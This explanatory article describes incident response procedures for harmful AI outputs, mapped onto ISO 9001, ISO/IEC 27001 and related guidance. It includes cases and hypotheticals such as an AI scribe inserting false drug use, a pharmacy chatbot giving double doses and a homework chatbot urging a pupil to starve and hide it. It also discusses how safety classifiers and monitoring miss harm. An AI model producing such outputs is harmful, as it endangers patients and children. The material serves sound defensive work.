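# Incident response procedures for harmful AI outputs

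## What counts as a harmful AI output, and the steps of a response

An incident response procedure is an organisation's written plan for who takes charge when something goes wrong, what they switch off first, whom they tell and how they keep the problem from coming back. Computer security teams have used such plans for decades, and manufacturers have long had similar ones for defective goods. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence now need them for harmful outputs, meaning text, images, decisions or actions by an AI system that cause harm or create a risk of it. Examples include a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose and a damaging command run by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

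A case from Australia shows the kind of error an incident response procedure has to handle. Rebecca Green agreed to let an AI scribe, a program that listens to consultations and drafts medical notes, record her first appointment with a urologist. The urologist's letter to her family doctor stated that Green was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and gave this as a possible reason for earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. According to Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Green found the sentence herself and feared it would damage her workplace injury compensation case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She suspected the dictation or transcription process but could not determine exactly how the error occurred.

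Whoever takes a complaint like this has to decide quickly, with little information, whether the software has put false statements into other patients' letters too and whether the clinic should stop using it today. They also have to find out who has already read the letter, whether anyone outside the clinic needs to know, and whether a recording of the appointment still exists.

### Events, incidents and near misses

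Green's complaint began as an event, which is a sign, not yet assessed, that something may have gone wrong. An event becomes an incident when someone decides it is serious enough to start the response procedure. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not.

Computer security uses the word "event" more broadly. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, even a routine login, and an "adverse event" as one with a negative consequence. Under either definition, someone often has to analyse an event before anyone can call it an incident, so a procedure needs to name the person who does this.

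People disagree about where the threshold should lie. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

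- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the event could plausibly lead to one of these but has not done so, the OECD classes it as a hazard.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures and misuse, uses a broader definition. Its handbook for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), includes any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. Harm that nearly happened counts only if something independent of the system prevented it. For example, a robot that moves abnormally qualifies if a nearby worker has to unplug it, but normally not if it detects the problem and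 shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster clones the voice of someone the victim trusts, and a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers money. The database counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it is a hazard because nobody lost anything. Suppose the bank reports the call to the company whose software cloned the voice, and the company's procedure starts only when there is an "incident". If the company uses the OECD's definition, it files the report as a hazard and the fraudster's account may stay open for the next call, whereas under the database's definition someone has to act on the report. The OECD built its definition to inform policy and let countries compare records, and a threshold of actual harm suits that purpose. The broader definition is better for a company deciding what its staff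 should deal with, though it will give them more cases to handle.

The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards is also hard to apply. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, concerns the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, some of which gave dangerous advice to people with cancer or liver disease. The entry labels the case an incident because harm is "realized and ongoing", yet it names no injured patient and relies on experts' warnings about what could happen. Under the OECD's definitions, this looks closer to a hazard. A language model wrote the reasoning, as is usual in the monitor, so the label is weak evidence of how the OECD's experts would classify the case.

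There is no agreed definition of a harmful AI output. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that mature high-risk industries track near misses as a formal part of detection, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The laws that set reporting deadlines have their own, mostly narrower definitions. An organisation can use a broad definition to decide what it handles and the legal ones to decide what it must report.

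### The steps in order

Published procedures name and group the steps differently, but the work usually comes down to seven of them.

1. Preparation. Before anything happens, the organisation decides who will be in command, what counts as an incident and which records to keep. It also rehearses.
2. Detection. A sign of trouble reaches the organisation, from an automated monitor, an employee, a user or a journalist.
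3. Assessment. A named person judges whether the event is an incident, how severe it is and how many people it may have reached.
4. Containment. The team stops or limits the harm before it knows the cause. It may switch off a feature, or carry out a rollback, which means replacing the current version of a model or its instructions with an earlier one.
5. Notification. The organisation tells those who need to know: the people affected, customers, other companies, the authorities.
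6. Repair and recovery. Engineers remove the cause as far as they can find it, test the change and restore normal service. Staff also put right the damage already done, such as a false statement in a patient's file.
7. Review. The organisation writes down what happened, why, and what it will change, and the changes feed into the next round of preparation.

The steps of a response can overlap. NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle that a separate team completed once per incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them. In a blog post titled *Incident response for AI*, Microsoft's security division likewise puts containment first but has the investigation run at the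 same time. Notification sometimes cannot wait for a repair, because a family doctor with a false letter on file may act on it the next day.

The response to Green's complaint covered only some of these steps. The error was detected only because the patient happened to read her own letter. The urologist corrected the letter but did not find the cause of the error. She promised to review how her clinic used AI, but she did not answer questions from the Australian broadcaster ABC about what had changed, so nobody outside the clinic can tell whether the next patient's record will be correct.

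### Why AI outputs strain ordinary incident response

In a conventional software incident, responders replay what happened, find the faulty code and patch it. Because the same input gives the same bad result until the code is patched, a good result afterwards proves the repair. Microsoft argues that this approach fails for AI, and the first problem is the replay. A language model typically produces text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can give a harmful answer today and a harmless one tomorrow. An engineer who cannot reproduce a complaint therefore has not shown that it was mistaken.

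Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of question once in every 1,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need roughly 3,000 tries without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and even then only for questions like the ones she asked. If the public asks such questions a million times a day, the chatbot will give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. For this reason, Microsoft recommends a watch period after each repair, with sustained testing under varied conditions, whereas a conventional patch might need only a single test.

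The same numbers show why speed is a problem. A gap in a safety classifier, the filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. Automated monitoring helps but misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers production incidents in general, so the share for harmful outputs may differ. An automated filter could easily let through a false sentence about mushrooms that is fluent and medically plausible.

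Harmful outputs also fit badly into the categories that security teams use. Those teams sort incidents by whether data leaked (confidentiality), someone tampered with it (integrity) or a service went down (availability). NIST's guide uses a US statute's definition of an incident, the main clause of which covers threats to these three properties made "without lawful authority". The scribe in Green's case, however, had her consent and was doing its assigned job. A second clause covers violations of law or of an organisation's own policies, so it would include only those harmful outputs that a law or policy already forbids. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison may breach none of the three properties. Microsoft warns that if a classification system has no category for such harms, staff will file them under "other" and the organisation will lose track of them. Severity is also harder to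 rank, because the same kind of error matters far more in medical advice than in a trivia quiz.

A harmful output may have no single cause. It can result from the training data, later adjustments to the model, the documents the system looked up and the user's wording, all acting together. An investigation may narrow the contributing causes without isolating one, and Microsoft advises designing the response process so that it can proceed anyway. A fix can also address individual outputs but leave the wider behaviour in place, as happened with Google's AI health summaries. The Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, which carried a Guardian investigation, reports that Google removed its summaries for two exact searches about normal liver test results. Slightly reworded searches, such as "lft reference range", still brought up AI summaries. Removing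 the two was reasonable containment because it reduced exposure for people who might be ill, but it did not correct the general tendency to present test ranges without the context a patient needs.

Evidence can also be hard to obtain, partly because many AI systems keep few logs, delete them early and strip out names to protect users' privacy. Investigators may then be unable to establish what a user saw. Microsoft urges organisations to decide in advance how to balance privacy against the need for evidence. Green's urologist, who could not trace the sentence, is an example of the problems that missing evidence causes. Staff who review abusive images for days on end also face psychological strain that reading server logs does not cause, and tired or distressed reviewers make worse decisions.

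Microsoft slightly overstates the difference between AI and ordinary software incidents. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, and large outages often have several causes. An engineer with the exact prompt and model version can run the prompt a thousand times and measure how often the model fails, which is a usable substitute for replaying the incident. Microsoft also wants to keep the established practices of clear command, early containment, candid communication and a culture in which staff can raise a false alarm without penalty. The differences mostly affect what an organisation must log, how it classifies harm and when it may call a problem fixed.

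### Provider and deployer

A harmful output often involves two organisations, the provider that supplies the AI system and the deployer that uses it. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, describes a London patient who received an invitation to a diabetic screening because an AI-generated summary falsely recorded that he had diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also gave a made-up hospital address. Anima Health supplied the tool, called Annie, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was using it. NHS officials attributed the episode to a one-off human error.

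The deployer and the provider can each do things that the other cannot. The deployer knows the patient, and can correct the record and stop using the tool that afternoon. The provider can change the system and check whether an error that looks like a one-off to the deployer has also affected other customers. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident may be scattered across cloud companies, model developers and the businesses that build on their models, so that no single organisation sees them all. Each side's procedure therefore needs a contact at the other, and an agreement about who keeps which logs and who tells the people affected.

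A company's role depends on the system. Google is both the provider and the deployer of its search summaries. A firm that builds a medical scribe on another company's language model is a deployer of the model and the provider of the scribe.

### Management systems and the plan-do-check-act cycle

Much of the vocabulary for handling failures comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for industry. The relevant standards are ISO 9001 on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 42001 on artificial intelligence, which ISO issues jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). All three are management system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation runs and improves its processes, not for the product itself. For example, a product standard for toasters might set the highest safe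 temperature of the casing, while ISO 9001 requires the manufacturer to have a working method for catching and dealing with toasters that run too hot. A certificate under one of these standards therefore does not prove that a given chatbot gives safe answers.

The three standards share a four-stage cycle, plan-do-check-act. The organisation plans by setting objectives, weighing risks and deciding on its processes, then carries out the plan. It checks the results against the objectives through measurements and internal audits, then acts by changing whatever fell short. The next plan starts from those changes.

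A clinic with an AI scribe could start the cycle by planning for a doctor to read every drafted letter before it goes out. Green believes this check could have caught the error about her. The doctors would follow the rule for a month, and a colleague would then compare twenty letters with recordings of the appointments. If false statements were still getting through, the clinic would change the rule or stop using the scribe.

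This cycle runs slowly, on a calendar schedule, whereas the six steps after preparation must start without delay when an incident occurs, and a team may finish the first few within an hour. The cycle's planning stage covers preparation for incidents, and the review after an incident supplies evidence for the next check. To check results, a team needs a written description of a good result to compare them with. This is fairly easy to write for the temperature of a toaster, but much harder for a chatbot that will answer almost any question.

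## ISO 9001: handling a harmful output as a defective product

Once a team has written down what a good result is, it also needs a rule for dealing with a bad one, and ISO 9001 contains such a rule. The standard sets requirements for organisations that want to show they can consistently deliver products and services that satisfy their customers and the law. A product or service that fails its requirements is called a nonconforming output. The clauses are generic, so they apply to a company that runs a chatbot as well as to a factory or a dental practice.

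More than a million organisations in 189 countries use the standard, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview by the American National Standards Institute. Many pay an independent auditor to certify them, often because a customer or a public tender requires it. The number of certificates is uncertain. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 837,978 for 2023 and 1,474,118 for 2024, a rise of about three quarters that more likely reflects a change in who reported than real growth.

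### The 2026 edition

ISO (2026) launched a revised ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, replacing the 2015 edition. The foreword to the final draft, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), lists the main changes. Top managers must now promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour, organisations must treat risks and opportunities separately, and stronger rules apply to changes in the management system. ANSI describes the revision as mostly editorial improvements and clarifications. Global ACI, an international association of bodies that supervise certifiers, has set a three-year transition period. From 31 March 2028, certifiers may issue new certificates only to the 2026 edition.

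Clauses 8.7, on nonconforming outputs, and 10.2, on corrective action, matter most for harmful outputs. Both keep their numbers and substance in the 2026 edition. *Upcoming Changes in ISO 9001* (Mills, 2026) compares the 2025 draft with the 2015 text and lists no change to either clause. *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, from Advisera, a company that sells ISO training, covers the published edition and reports no change to 8.7 and only editorial changes to 10.2. An organisation that built its procedure on the 2015 wording can therefore keep that procedure.

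### Controlling the bad output

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A children's liquid painkiller comes in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other. A father asks how many millilitres to give, and the chatbot replies with the volume for the weaker bottle. He has the stronger one, so that volume would give his daughter a double dose. He notices that the label gives a different volume and complains.

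Clause 8.7 requires the organisation to identify a nonconforming output and control it so that nobody uses or delivers it by mistake. The organisation must then do at least one of four things: correct the output, segregate it or suspend supply, inform the customer, or obtain authorisation to accept it "under concession", which means releasing it despite the fault. It must check any corrected output again and keep a record. The table applies these steps to a toaster and to the chatbot.

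| Step | Toaster that runs too hot | Chatbot that gives double doses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | An inspector tags the toaster and others from the same batch | Staff search the logs for wrong answers from the same model version, instructions and reference documents |
| Segregate or suspend | Warehouse staff lock the batch away | Engineers switch off dose answers and display a pharmacist's phone number |
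| Inform the customer | The manufacturer writes to shops and buyers | The pharmacy contacts every parent it can trace who received a wrong dose |
| Correct, or accept under concession | Workers replace the thermostat; a buyer may agree to accept a scratched casing | A pharmacist sends the right dose; nobody may grant a concession for a wrong one |
| Verify again | The inspector measures the temperature | Testers put a large number of dose questions to the chatbot |
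| Keep a record | The file describes the fault, the action, any concession and who decided | The file also includes the question, the answer and the exact configuration |

A factory can inspect a toaster before shipping it, but a chatbot delivers its answer as it writes it, so switching it off after a harmful answer protects only parents who ask later. Clause 8.7 also covers faults found after delivery. To catch errors before delivery, the pharmacy could have a separate program check every dose against an approved table before the answer appears on the screen.

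Informing the customer is only one of the four options. The pharmacy could correct the father's answer, file the record and satisfy the clause without telling any other parent, although another child might be due a second dose in a few hours. The aerospace industry uses a stricter version of ISO 9001, reproduced in a company manual page titled *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs*. This version adds a duty to report faults in delivered products promptly to the customer and other relevant parties, such as regulators. A procedure for harmful AI outputs should include the same duty and state who the customer is. If a software company supplied the chatbot, the software company's customer is the pharmacy, and perhaps only the pharmacy can reach the parents.

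A company that knows about a flaw and leaves its chatbot online is in effect granting itself a concession. This may be sensible for a flaw such as clumsy phrasing. Clause 8.7 requires the record to identify the authority that made the decision, which makes it harder for a known danger to stay online because nobody decided anything. Under the aerospace version, the organisation responsible for the design, or its delegate, must approve accepting a faulty product as it is. The customer must also approve if the fault breaches the contract. Under that rule, the pharmacy's marketing manager could not approve a flawed chatbot alone.

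ISO 9001 requires records of all this but no written procedure. ISO 9001 Checklist's *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs* says that the 2008 edition required one and that the 2015 and 2026 editions do not. The company sells templates for such procedures, so it has no reason to understate the need for them. The aerospace version requires a written process, including who may decide what happens to a faulty product. Staff need to know who that person is when a chatbot is giving wrong doses on a Saturday night, so the aerospace rule is again the better model.

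### Correction and corrective action

The pharmacist's message to the father is a correction. It fixes one answer, but the next parent with the stronger bottle may still be told to give a double dose. ISO defines a corrective action as one that eliminates the cause of a nonconformity and prevents it from recurring. Clause 10.2 covers both corrections and corrective actions, and at the pharmacy it might work as follows.

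1. React. Staff suspend dose answers, send the right dose and deal with the consequences, for example by asking whether any child has already taken too much and needs a doctor.
2. Find the cause. The logs contain 40 wrong answers, all about the same painkiller. Its reference document lists both strengths in one table, and the chatbot never asks which bottle the parent has.
3. Look for similar cases. The chain sells eleven other medicines in two strengths, and its app uses the same documents.
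4. Act. Pharmacists split the tables. Engineers make the chatbot ask for the strength, and block any dose answer that does not state one.
5. Check that the action worked. The team tests the chatbot before restoring the service and searches the logs again a month later.
6. Update the plans if necessary. The chain adds mixed-up strengths to its list of risks and makes a pharmacist responsible for testing each new reference document.

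Engineers under pressure may make a correction that only looks like a corrective action. They could block the exact question the father asked, and a test with that question would then pass. Google made this kind of correction when it removed its health summaries for two exact searches. If a company stops there, the problem may well return, as harmful output from xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025 and 2026.

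Clause 10.2 requires corrective actions to be in proportion to a mistake's effects, so not every mistake needs a full investigation. A wrong closing time for one shop may need only a correction, though the organisation must still consider whether the cause needs removing. NHS officials attributed the false diabetes record to a one-off human error, but clause 10.2 would still require the organisation to find out whether similar errors existed or could occur.

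Even if the pharmacy never learns why the model chose the weaker bottle, it can treat the missing check between the model and the parent as a cause, because that is a fault in its own process that it can fix. If the fault lies in another company's model, the pharmacy cannot retrain it. The aerospace version of ISO 9001 requires organisations to pass the demand for corrective action on to the supplier in such cases, and a contract for an AI model could include the same duty.

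ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI, has its own corrective-action clause because *Annex SL* (2021) gives ISO's management system standards a common structure and identical core text.

### Records and management review

ISO uses the term "documented information" for both instructions on how to work and records that prove what happened. The record of a nonconforming output must describe the fault, the actions taken and any concession, and identify who decided how to handle it. The record of a corrective action must also include the results.

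Clause 8.7 sets minimum requirements, and a useless record could meet them. "Chatbot gave wrong dose of painkiller; engineer fixed it; chief pharmacist approved" contains nearly everything the clause requires, but nobody could repeat the test from it six months later. To make the test repeatable, the file needs the full conversation, the time, the model version, the instructions the model was running under and the documents it looked up.

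Top managers also use the records in the management review, a meeting held at planned intervals to examine how well the whole system is working. They must consider nonconformities and corrective actions, among other subjects. According to Mills, the 2026 edition requires the review to include every item on the standard's list, whereas managers previously only had to take the items into consideration. The review must also cover changes in what affected parties need and expect. Advisera adds that the results must include decisions on improvements, resources and changes to the system.

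The management review can reveal patterns across complaints. Four teams may each have closed a complaint about a different medicine as an isolated mistake, and only someone who reads all four files will notice that each complaint involved two strengths of the same medicine. Top managers can also pay for another pharmacist to check the documents, which the on-call engineer cannot do.

### How many clean tests show that a fix worked

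Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 at that confidence therefore takes roughly 3,000 tests without a failure.

If the chatbot fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which it would pass them all only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3% after 100 clean answers and 0.1% after 3,000.

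Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how severe the harm is and how many questions the system answers. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the pharmacy would need 300,000 answers with no defects. That is too many for pharmacists to read one by one, but a program could check them against an approved table.

The rule holds only under certain conditions:

- The tests must be independent. Three thousand rewordings of the father's question are mostly the same test repeated, and they say almost nothing about other medicines.
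- The questions must resemble what parents really ask, in roughly the same mix, including misspellings and weights in pounds. A random sample from the logs, with names removed, is better than questions that engineers invent.
- The system must stay the same. A new model version or a new reference document calls for a new test.
- The marking must be right. If the marker overlooks wrong doses, a clean run proves little.

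Repeating the tests until the chatbot passes also weakens the result. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and none of the engineers' fixes has any effect, each round of 3,000 tests has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one finds none is about 40%. The record should therefore list every round, including the failed ones. A single failure need not disqualify the chatbot, since one that is wrong only once in 10,000 answers would fail at least one of 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time. It does raise the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests.

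Manufacturers face a similar problem with what ISO says is often called a "special process", one whose output can't be readily or economically checked. Welding is an example, since bending a joint until it breaks tests its strength but ruins it. Advisera explains that ISO 9001 requires the organisation to validate such a process itself and to repeat the validation periodically. The chatbot is similar because a pharmacist can't check each answer in time. The pharmacy therefore has to test how the chatbot produces answers before release and at intervals afterwards.

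### Harm that breaks no requirement

A nonconformity is the non-fulfilment of a requirement, so an output that meets every requirement cannot be nonconforming, however much harm it does. But ISO defines a requirement broadly, as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". A requirement can therefore apply without being written down, such as the requirement that a dose be correct for the bottle the parent is holding.

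The definition is less useful where expectations are unsettled. "Generally implied" means that custom or common practice supports the expectation, and chatbots are too new to have many customs. Suppose a companion chatbot agrees with a lonely user's decision to stop seeing his friends. The chatbot may not have broken any law, specification or established custom. A quality manager who follows the definition closely could conclude that there is no nonconformity and never start the procedure.

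Harm to people who are not customers is also difficult to handle under ISO 9001. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a classmate and gets what he asked for. In ISO 9001, "product" and "service" refer only to things intended for, or required by, a customer. The classmate is an interested party, a category that includes anyone affected by a decision or activity, but the organisation decides which of those parties' requirements its quality system will address. The picture is nonconforming if the law forbids it, whatever the customer thinks, and otherwise its status depends on the company's own rules.

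ISO's wider concept of quality can include effects on the classmate. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) compares the old and new editions of ISO 9000, the companion vocabulary, and includes the 2015 statement that quality depends partly on the "intended and unintended impact on relevant interested parties". Because that statement only explains a concept, an auditor cannot fail a company for neglecting it.

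An organisation can close much of this gap by writing its own requirements, such as a ban on sexual images of real people, because ISO accepts requirements set by the organisation itself. But it cannot foresee every harm, so the incident procedure should start whenever an output causes harm or creates a risk of it, even if no one can identify a requirement it broke. If no requirement covered the harm, the corrective action includes writing one.

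### What a certificate is worth

Critics have long argued that certification rewards paperwork, because an auditor who visits for a few days can check records more easily than results. Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, interviewed people in certified organisations. Some were enthusiastic about the standard, some resisted it, and others followed it ceremonially, without much belief in it. The new clause on ethical behaviour may encourage more ceremonial compliance. Mills, who has audited companies against ISO 9001 since 1996, hopes that organisations will have to change nothing to comply, and notes that the clause requires only evidence they already produce.

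Certifiers reply that audits look at effectiveness. NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16 2026* makes this argument, though NSF sells certification and offers no data for it. The standard's text partly supports them. It prescribes no uniform set of documents, and clause 10.2 requires organisations to check whether their corrective actions worked. A company that kept perfect records but repeated the same wrong dose every month would be in breach of the standard, although an auditor might miss it.

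Some evidence also suggests that certified companies do better. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, and matching on size or industry cannot fully remove that bias. Survival and sales are also only indirect evidence of whether a company catches its defects, and the study long predates chatbots.

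An ISO 9001 certificate may not cover the chatbot. The organisation sets the scope of its own quality system and must state which types of products and services it includes, so a pharmacy chain could hold a valid certificate that covers only dispensing medicines. A hospital that wants to buy the chatbot should read the scope first, then ask for the last few corrective action records and the number of tests supporting each fix.

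## ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001: handling a harmful output as a security incident

ISO 9001 sets out how an organisation should deal with a bad output and its cause, but it sets no time limits. The organisation may have only hours to find out whether a complaint points to an isolated mistake or a danger to thousands of people. Computer security teams do this kind of work routinely, and many follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for protecting information.

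ISO/IEC 27001 protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and security teams classify incidents by these three properties. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete, so inaccurate information lacks integrity even if no one has tampered with it.

Suppose a company supplies a homework chatbot to schools. A 14-year-old pupil asks it about her weight, and it recommends eating dangerously little and suggests ways to hide this from her parents. A teacher sees the conversation on the girl's screen and emails the company. No data has leaked, nobody has tampered with anything and the service is running normally. The company can still make good use of the security controls, but it has to adapt nearly all of them.

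### How the Annex A controls work

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO/IEC, 2022) describe the management system, and an organisation that claims to conform must meet all of them. One clause requires it to assess the risks of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability, then choose controls for those risks, such as a locked server room or a rule that two people must approve a payment.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls. The organisation compares the controls it has chosen with this list to make sure it has overlooked nothing. In a Statement of Applicability, it then lists the necessary controls, records whether it has implemented them, and justifies leaving out any from Annex A. It can also add controls of its own.

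Most of the controls are one sentence long. Control 5.26 requires organisations to respond to incidents "in accordance with the documented procedures", so they need a written procedure, which ISO 9001 does not require. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives detailed advice, and India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27002 : 2022* (2022). The advice is optional because organisations are certified only against ISO/IEC 27001.

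Organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move from the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 to the current 2022 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. Older guides use the 2013 numbering, which puts the incident controls in section A.16.

### Preparing for an incident

Another standard, ISO/IEC 27035, divides incident work into five phases: plan and prepare, detect and report, assess and decide, respond, and learn lessons. The "respond" phase covers containment, notification and repair. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical edition of the standard's first part as *IS/ISO/IEC 27035-1 : 2023* (2023).

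Control 5.24 requires an organisation to define its incident processes, roles and responsibilities in advance. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends preparing for different scenarios, agreeing with management how quickly to resolve incidents, and letting only competent people handle them. A security team's usual scenarios include malware and stolen passwords. The homework company would have to add dangerous health advice, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. It would also need a doctor it can phone, because an engineer who can trace an intruder through a network may not recognise a dangerous meal plan.

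Control 5.5 requires contact with relevant authorities, and the guidance is to decide in advance when to contact them and who will do it. A security team probably has contacts at the data protection regulator and the cybercrime police, but after a harmful output the company may need to reach child protection services or a medicines regulator instead. Some laws also set deadlines for reporting.

### Noticing the harm

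Control 6.8 requires organisations to give staff a way to report suspected events. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends making reporting as easy as possible, and its list of things to report includes human errors and software that behaves abnormally. But the control covers only people who work under the organisation's direction. The teacher works for the school, so the company could comply with 6.8 without giving her, the girl or the girl's parents any way to report the diet.

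The guidance also warns people not to test a suspected weakness themselves, because a test can damage the system, obscure evidence or look like misuse. This is good advice for harmful outputs too. If a sales employee types the girl's question into the chatbot twenty times to see whether it gives the same answer, investigators will have to separate twenty extra conversations from the real ones. If the output is a sexual image of a child, reproducing it may be a crime. Investigators need to repeat the girl's question, perhaps thousands of times, but they should use a separate copy of the system.

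Control 8.15 requires organisations to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. The recommended contents include user IDs, times, devices and network addresses. Such a log might show that the girl logged on at 16:10 and sent twelve messages, but not what the chatbot wrote. For a harmful output, the log also needs to include the conversation and the exact configuration that produced it. The standard's list does include changes to a system's configuration, which can help investigators find the cause. If complaints began on Tuesday afternoon and engineers had changed the chatbot's instructions that morning, investigators would know to check that change first.

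Control 8.16 requires monitoring for anomalous behaviour. The usual method is to set a baseline of normal behaviour and raise an alert when the system departs from it. For AI systems, Microsoft suggests watching for unusual patterns in outputs, surges in user reports, and shifts in the confidence scores of safety classifiers. These signals can reveal that an update has made a chatbot worse. But if the chatbot has given bad diet advice since its launch, that advice is part of the baseline and no alert goes off. So the company also has to check samples of conversations against a written description of acceptable answers.

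Even a good classifier creates a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose pupils have a million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a dangerous answer. The classifier catches 90 of these but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. That makes about 10,100 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in 100 is real. Reading them all at a minute each would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company raises the threshold so that only 0.1% of harmless conversations are flagged, the alerts fall to about 1,100, but the classifier might then catch only 60 of the dangerous answers. When children's health is at stake, it is probably better to keep the lower threshold and have people read the alerts about food and self-harm first.

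### Deciding what comes first

Under control 5.25, the organisation assesses events and decides which are incidents. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends using agreed criteria and recording each decision in enough detail for others to check it later. ISO 9001 requires action in proportion to each fault but has no comparable step for sorting incoming reports.

The criteria for treating a harmful output as a security incident need care, because the security standards define an incident by harm to the organisation. ISO/IEC 27035-1 describes an incident as one or more related events that can harm an organisation's assets or compromise its operations. An asset is anything of value to the organisation.

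The homework company should rank reports by how badly someone could be hurt, how many others may have received similar answers, and whether the system is still giving them. Three reports might reach the company on the same afternoon: the login page has failed for 40,000 pupils, the chatbot has given the wrong date for a battle, and the teacher has written about the diet. By these criteria the diet comes first, even though only one person has complained. A scheme built on the security definition would put the login failure first, because it has stopped the company's operations, and might rank the diet alongside the battle, as one bad answer to one user.

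### Responding within hours

ISO/IEC 27035-1 recommends resolving an incident within a defined time frame to avoid unacceptable damage, and notes that delay matters less for a nonconformity. This is the clearest difference in pace between the security standards and ISO 9001, although each organisation has to set its own time frame.

Microsoft divides its response into three stages. In the first hour, responders try to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the blocks to thousands of related items, which requires automation. Later, they make lasting changes to the classifiers or the model. Microsoft doesn't report how often it meets these targets, but a company that has none could reasonably start with them.

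The guidance on control 5.26 includes containing the affected systems if the consequences can spread, collecting evidence as soon as possible, logging the steps taken in response, coordinating with suppliers and clients, and formally closing the incident. The homework company could contain the harm by switching off answers about food and weight and displaying a helpline number. It could also roll the chatbot back to an earlier version, but engineers should first save the version that recommended the diet so that it can be tested later for what else it might have told pupils.

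ISO/IEC 27002 recommends sharing details of an incident on a need-to-know basis, which suits harmful outputs less well than intrusions. An intruder could exploit those details, but a pupil who has received a dangerous diet is safer if someone tells her. The company should assume that affected people need to know, unless there is a specific reason to hold back. It should also consider how to tell them, because an automatic email to parents could expose a private conversation. The member of school staff responsible for child protection may be better placed to speak to the girl.

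Control 5.27 requires the organisation to use what it learns from incidents to strengthen its controls. The guidance recommends tracking the types, volumes and costs of incidents. Cost is a poor measure of a harmful output, because an output may make someone ill without costing the organisation anything. The organisation should also count the people exposed and the people hurt, and add questions like the one that led to the harmful output to the tests that every new version must pass.

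### Evidence that survives scrutiny

ISO 9001 requires records of what an organisation did about a fault. Security teams often need evidence that will also convince someone with a reason to doubt it, such as a court or an employee facing dismissal. Control 5.28 requires procedures for identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving it. According to ISO/IEC 27002, the organisation should be able to show that the records are complete and free of tampering, that copies match the originals, and that the system the records came from was working correctly at the time. For the homework company, the third condition applies to the logging system, since the chatbot was not working correctly.

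The company could preserve the evidence as follows.

1. Copy the conversation from the server's logs, because a screenshot is easy to fake.
2. Calculate a hash of the file. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma, so an investigator can check later that the copy still matches the original.
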